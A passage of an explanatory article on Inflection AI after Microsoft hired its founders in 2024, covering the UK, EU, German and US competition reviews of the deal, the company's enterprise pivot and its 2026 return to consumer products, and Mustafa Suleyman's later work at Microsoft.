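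Microsoft objected that the data left out mobile apps and chatbots built into other products, and that it had hurriedly picked the 14 websites to help the CMA. Missing websites could hardly have changed the result, because they would have needed at least 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 put together to bring the combined share below 25%.

Microsoft also objected that the people it had hired had no share of the chatbot market, because Inflection still had Pi and its users. The CMA replied that visits to Pi just before the deal were the best available measure of the strength of the business that had moved. This is the weakest step in the CMA's reasoning, since the deal transferred none of Pi's users to Microsoft.

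In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but its reasons support its treatment of ChatGPT. UK law recognises three levels of control, and the lowest, material influence, is enough to bring two enterprises together. The CMA found that Microsoft had held this influence since 2019 but had not gained the power to decide OpenAI's policy, which is the next level up. Without a change in the level of control, there was no new merger to review. Microsoft acknowledged its influence, although OpenAI had at first denied it.

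The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI when it was made, because OpenAI was not then selling anything in the UK, and by 2025 it was too late to do so. The CMA therefore could not review how Microsoft had gained its influence over ChatGPT, although it could use that influence as grounds to review the Inflection deal, which involved a much smaller chatbot.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

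The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because it found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition in either consumer chatbots or foundation models. Pi ranked 10th of 14 chatbots, well behind the 9th. Its share of UK visits stayed roughly flat between January and April 2024, while many rivals grew.

This fits poorly with the growth of around 10% a week that Suleyman had reported in March. Some of the growth could have been outside the UK or in the app, which the website data did not cover. But the CMA also looked at monthly user numbers in the UK and worldwide, and concluded that Inflection was not growing relative to its competitors.

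Inflection believed that it led the industry in EQ, but rivals were not worried. Many knew little about Inflection, and one that thought EQ very important for chatbots was unfamiliar with Pi's. Another called EQ a marginal advantage at best for most chatbots. Several said that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Character.ai already had good EQ. With no objective measure of EQ, the CMA could not establish whether Pi's was better. It relied instead on evidence of how rivals behaved, and found that Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors in its internal documents but rarely mentioned Inflection.

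Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage. None of the potential customers the CMA spoke to identified anything that made Inflection more attractive than better-established suppliers.

The case for clearing the deal is convincing on Pi but less complete on the value of the team. Two competitors named Inflection's engineers and managers among its main strengths, and one also valued its independence from the large technology companies. The CMA accepted that the team was an advantage but concluded that Inflection's ability to innovate was not strong compared with its rivals'. The same people might have built a more successful product outside Microsoft, but nobody gave the CMA evidence that Inflection could have become a stronger competitor.

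### The reviews in Brussels, Germany and Washington

The European Commission did not assess the deal's effect on competition. Inflection's sales were too small for an ordinary EU merger review, but seven member states asked the Commission to take the case. On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept such requests from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. That ruling concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test maker Grail. The seven countries withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the Inflection case later that month. It said it nevertheless regarded the agreements as a merger under EU law.

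In November 2024, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, similarly concluded that hiring almost all of a company's staff and licensing its technology could amount to a merger. German law allows it to review expensive deals for companies with little revenue only if the target has substantial operations in Germany. Inflection had no such operations, so the authority could not review the deal.

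In the United States, the form of the deal mattered more. Companies generally had to report acquisitions worth at least $119.5 million to the authorities in 2024 (Redmond Channel Partner, 2024). Hiring people does not count as an acquisition under those rules, and taking a non-exclusive licence usually does not either. Microsoft could therefore spend a reported $650 million without seeking approval in advance, unless the agreements amounted to a disguised acquisition.

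News emerged in June 2024 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Microsoft and Inflection had arranged their deal to give Microsoft control while avoiding review. According to Engadget's *FTC launches an antitrust probe into Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI*, the FTC had sent both companies subpoenas for documents from the previous two years. If it found that they had, it could seek a fine and suspend the transaction. Inflection denied that Microsoft had any power over it, and Microsoft told GeekWire it was confident it had complied with the reporting law.

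The FTC does not appear to have announced any result from this inquiry by December 2026. Its wider investigation of Microsoft continued after Donald Trump returned to office. Fortune (2025) reported that the FTC had demanded information about Microsoft's AI business going back to 2016, including its training costs and data centres. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the FTC demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors about its licensing and other business practices.

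### Later deals and the argument over them

Other technology companies soon made similar deals, often called acqui-hires or "reverse acqui-hires". Amazon hired the founders of the AI start-up Adept and licensed its technology in June 2024, and Google made a similar arrangement with Character.AI that August. In 2025 Google hired the co-founders and some of the researchers of Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip company Groq and hire its chief executive. Three US senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), urged the antitrust authorities not to let such deals escape the usual merger reviews, warning of higher prices and less innovation. They noted that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had said on 16 January 2026 that the agency would investigate acqui-hires by large technology companies.

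Critics had suspected from the start that Microsoft chose the structure to avoid regulators. The Information reported that it "appeared designed to avoid regulatory scrutiny" and quoted one person who called it "A Lina Khan circumvention maneuver". Khan chaired the FTC at the time. Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, defended such partnerships in Quartz's *Microsoft's weird Inflection AI deal is now in the antitrust spotlight*, saying they "should be applauded" because they combine complementary technologies.

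These deals are also arguably a fair way out of a struggling company. Inflection's investors were promised their money back with a small profit, most of its staff got jobs at a company with far more computing power, and Inflection survived. But an ordinary acquisition could have given investors and staff the same benefits, and Microsoft would have had to report it in the United States before completing it. The unusual structure probably made little difference in the EU and Germany, where the authorities were willing to treat the deal as a merger but lacked the power to review it because Inflection did so little business in Europe.

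## The company and its former staff after the deal, 2024 to 2026

The Microsoft deal left Inflection with a chatbot, trained models and hardly anyone who knew how to run them. According to Hays's *Inflection’s CEO talks about rebuilding a startup* (2024), one person said that only the new chief executive and the chief legal officer remained, "staring at each other". The chief executive, Sean White, had led research and development at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Hoffman, an old friend and the only founder still involved, had recruited him.

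In May 2024, White introduced three more executives in *Redefining the Future of AI* (White, 2024). Vibhu Mittal, the chief technology officer, had worked on the first prototype of Google Translate. Ted Shelton, the chief operating officer, came from the consultancy Bain, and Ian McCarthy, the head of product, had worked at Microsoft and LinkedIn. The company had about 12 staff at the time. White told VentureBeat that several people from the old team had promised to help keep the systems running during the transition.

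Hoffman said that Inflection had "real money", enough for 18 months, but would not give a figure. Based on the reported terms of the deal, if Inflection paid its investors in cash, it could have kept at most about $400 million, even if it had spent nothing in its first two years.

### How close Pi came to closing

White's team planned to sell Pi's conversational style to other companies. Inflection would provide businesses with chatbots that used each company's own tone of voice, for customers or staff, and license the technology to firms that supply chatbots to others. The plan had no obvious role for the free, public Pi.

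Mittal (2025) wrote in *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* that chips were Inflection's largest single expense, so one of the new team's first decisions was to reduce Pi's traffic. Neowin's *Inflection pivots from personal chatbot after Microsoft nabs founders* reported that the company announced in May 2024 that it would remove Pi from WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. Mittal wrote that it also removed Pi from Telegram and Signal. The number of users fell, but costs did not fall as hoped, because people say more than they type and many of the most loyal users had moved to Pi's own apps, where they discovered that they could talk to it aloud.

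On 26 August 2024 White announced a cap on free messages, to take effect over the following months. He told Axios that it would affect people who sent "many, many messages a minute" for hours at a time. In March, Inflection had advertised that one in ten conversations lasted more than an hour. The decision to limit the heaviest users supports the founders' claim that they had no commercial reason to keep people talking.

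Until shortly before that announcement, Inflection had been considering phasing out the consumer version entirely, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*. TechCrunch's *Five months after Microsoft hired its founders, Inflection adds usage caps* reports that the company had at first planned to close it. White said only that he had thought about withdrawing Pi from "certain areas or markets" and no longer saw the need. Inflection evidently considered closure seriously that summer, though it never announced a date. Mittal said Pi was worth keeping because few companies could show business customers a chatbot running on that scale.

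The cap came with a tool that let users download their whole conversation history as searchable text, with a digital signature so that another service could check that it was genuine. In *The Future of Pi*, White called Inflection's model "the first LLM to allow you to own your own intelligence", though users of many major chatbots could already download their histories. Getting another chatbot to use the file is harder. Inflection was working on a shared format with a non-profit, the Data Transfer Initiative, which argued in *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) that services also needed to build ways of importing such data.

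### Inflection 3.0 and the business product

Inflection launched its business product, Inflection for Enterprise, on 7 October 2024, along with a new generation of models, Inflection 3.0. Developers could also use the models in their own software through an API. Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models* describes two versions, a Pi model for conversation, including customer support, and a Productivity model for following instructions precisely.

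Both of Inflection's models cost $2.50 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A support query with 2,000 tokens of background and a 500-token answer would have cost one cent. OpenAI charged the same rates for GPT-4o, which could take in 128,000 tokens at once. Inflection's models could take in only about 8,000, or roughly 6,000 words, so a developer would have needed a strong preference for Pi's manner to choose them.

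The main product was a model fine-tuned for a single customer. The easy way to give a chatbot a personality is to describe it in the instructions that accompany each conversation, but White told VentureBeat that such a chatbot "will frequently get confused about which personality it is". He thought fine-tuning kept the personality steadier because it changes the model's weights.

Tuning began with the customer's material, such as its policies, past writing and product information. The customer's employees then helped train the model, which Inflection AI's *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise* calls "reinforcement learning from employee feedback". The process presumably worked like the training that produced Pi, but with the customer's staff judging the answers. A bank's compliance officer, for example, would notice mistakes that an outside contractor would miss. The bank also wouldn't have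 to send confidential documents to contractors, because the tuning could run on its own computers.

Inflection claimed that no other system let a company own its data, its tuned model and the system the model ran on. But a company could already download an openly available model, such as Meta's Llama, and tune it on its own machines. Inflection acknowledged this option but said it took a lot of time and skill, so in effect it was selling expertise and ready-made tools.

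### Intel's chips and three small acquisitions

Pi had run on Nvidia's chips, but the new product ran on Intel's Gaudi 3. Mittal said Nvidia's chips were so scarce that cloud companies wanted long leases paid up front, and that business customers would face the same problem. Switching chips took several weeks and hundreds of rewrites of the low-level routines that run a model on a particular chip.

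Intel promised up to twice the performance for the price. It based this on its own test of two Gaudi 3 chips, Nvidia's published results for two H100s, and its own estimates of what each chip cost. The test covered only short prompts with long answers. The promise was a reasonable sales claim but weak evidence of what a customer would save. Intel expected to be an early customer, and it and Inflection planned to sell a ready-to-use machine, with the software installed, in early 2025. Mittal's list of achievements from March 2025 includes installations on customers' premises but not this machine.

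Inflection bought three small companies in late 2024. Boundaryless, a European firm, automated routine office work, often with software from Inflection's partner UiPath. BoostKPI had built an AI data analyst that answered questions about a company's figures in ordinary language. Jelled.ai made software that sorted employees' email and drafted replies in their style. Inflection planned to build the BoostKPI and Jelled.ai tools into its business product so that the product could work with a customer's data and messages as well as hold conversations.

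White was sceptical of the excitement about AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. He told Tech Brew, in *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, that agents that read a computer screen succeeded about 40% of the time. Inflection preferred to have the language model interpret a request and UiPath's conventional software carry it out. That was a sensible choice in March 2025, though agents have improved a lot since then.

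### Out of the race for larger models

In November 2024 White said Inflection would stop competing to build next-generation models. He later told Tech Brew that some companies were trying to build systems with 500,000 or even a million GPUs, and "we're not going to go into that race". A system with 500,000 GPUs would be more than 20 times the size of the cluster Inflection had planned in 2023. White also called the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) "a distraction" from making tools that help people and organisations.

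As another reason, he told Hays that AI companies had probably used up the free text on the internet but had used little of the information inside businesses. If he was right, a small company could gain more from tuning models on its customers' records than from training a slightly larger general model.

Inflection kept training models, although White had given up competing with the leading laboratories. In March 2025 Mittal announced that a new family was nearly ready. It used a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each token, making it faster and cheaper to run. The smallest versions would run on a phone without a connection. Mittal's only evidence of quality was a "top-tier" score on HellaSwag, a test that GPT-4 had nearly mastered two years earlier. White said that some of the new models were larger than Inflection's earlier ones.

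### Staff, customers and revenue

By December 2024 Inflection had about 70 employees, including staff from its acquisitions. White thought this was slightly more than before the deal, which fits Axios' figure of 50 to 70 at the start of the year. No later headcount appears to be public.

White would not tell Hays how many business customers Inflection had, and named only Intel. Three months later he told Tech Brew that "hundreds of people" were paying to use the API and that an unnamed company was using the private version for wealth management. TechCrunch had reported that 13,000 organisations were interested in the API, so at most a small fraction had become paying customers by then.

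Inflection does not appear to have published any revenue figure. The 18 months of funding that Hoffman described would have run out in late 2025, but the company was launching products in July 2026. It must have spent more slowly than he expected, earned some money or raised more, but no public evidence shows which.

### The return to consumers

On 21 July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) announced Inflection AI Labs, which would release experimental products and research. Its first experiment was Pi Journeys. The company also updated Pi's voice and memory and added reminders, to-do lists and shopping help. These tools were a small step towards the "chief of staff" that Suleyman had first described.

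Pi Journeys adapts to the user's stage of life. Inflection AI's product page, *Journeys AI*, gives examples including a young adult, a new parent, someone caring for a relative, and an older person who wants to keep family stories. The app helps a carer, for instance, keep track of appointments and medicines. It remembers only the people a user mentions, and the user can see and edit every note about them. It can draft a message to a friend but will not send it until the user agrees.

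This design is a more concrete answer to the old worry that a companion chatbot replaces human company. Pi Journeys is supposed to point out which friends a user has stopped contacting and help the user get back in touch. There appears to be no independent review or usage figure, so it is unknown whether it does this in practice. Inflection cited its own consumer research in support, which found that people use about two AI tools a day and value emotional understanding. The announcement gives no sample size, and Inflection has a commercial interest in these findings because it is promoting a second-choice chatbot.

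Inflection said that everything ran on "custom fine-tuned models" but did not name the base models they were built on. Inflection AI's *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence* mentions "distillation from our proprietary foundation models", which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This suggests at least some of the models descend from Inflection's own. But VentureBeat's *Inflection AI returns to consumer market with Pi Journeys after Microsoft upheaval* describes a system that combines several models instead of relying on a single proprietary one. The most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of Inflection's models and other companies'. That would be a change from 2023, when Inflection made a point of doing everything in house.

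Inflection still intends to serve businesses. White told VentureBeat that consumer products would let the company test ideas quickly, and that it planned to bring the results to business customers within six months.

### The people who went to Microsoft

Suleyman's first big project at Microsoft resembled his last one at Inflection. In October 2024 Microsoft relaunched the consumer version of Copilot as "an AI companion for everyone", with a warmer manner and a voice. By June 2026 Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, was running Copilot instead of Suleyman, according to Herrera's *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026). Constantin reported in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (2026) that Andreou was merging the consumer and business teams.

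Suleyman's division also built its own models, starting with MAI-1-preview in August 2025. That November he announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. New terms with OpenAI in April 2026 gave Microsoft more freedom to pursue superintelligence alone (Dellinger, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Insists He’s Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*, 2026). By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the team and described self-sufficiency in AI as its long-term mission (Foley, *Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in December 2026. Simonyan's current role is unclear.

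Suleyman now expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. But in June 2026 he backed away from an earlier forecast about white-collar jobs and said instead that AI would take over mundane tasks over the next 18 months, as Okemwa reported in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (2026), he has also argued that AI should be provably under control before its release. That standard is stricter than any Inflection published while he ran it.

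In an August 2025 essay, Suleyman argued that developers should not build AI that seems conscious. He thought they could build such an AI within two or three years by giving it fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims to have experiences, and its own goals. He saw no evidence that existing models were conscious, but worried that people would believe AI was conscious whether or not it was, become attached to it and campaign for its rights. In December 2026 he again insisted that models are not conscious, as Lichtenberg reported in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (2026).

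Pi had the first two of those ingredients and a limited form of the third. White told VentureBeat that he had asked Pi about a local sandwich while visiting family, and that after he got home Pi asked, unprompted, whether he had tried it. He called this "crazy and magic". The warmth and memory that made people like Pi are also on Suleyman's list of what makes an AI seem conscious, and Inflection has since given Pi a better memory. But his essay objected to AI that poses as a person, and he could fairly reply that Pi was meant to be clear that it was software and that it turned down romance. He was still building companions at Microsoft when he wrote the essay.
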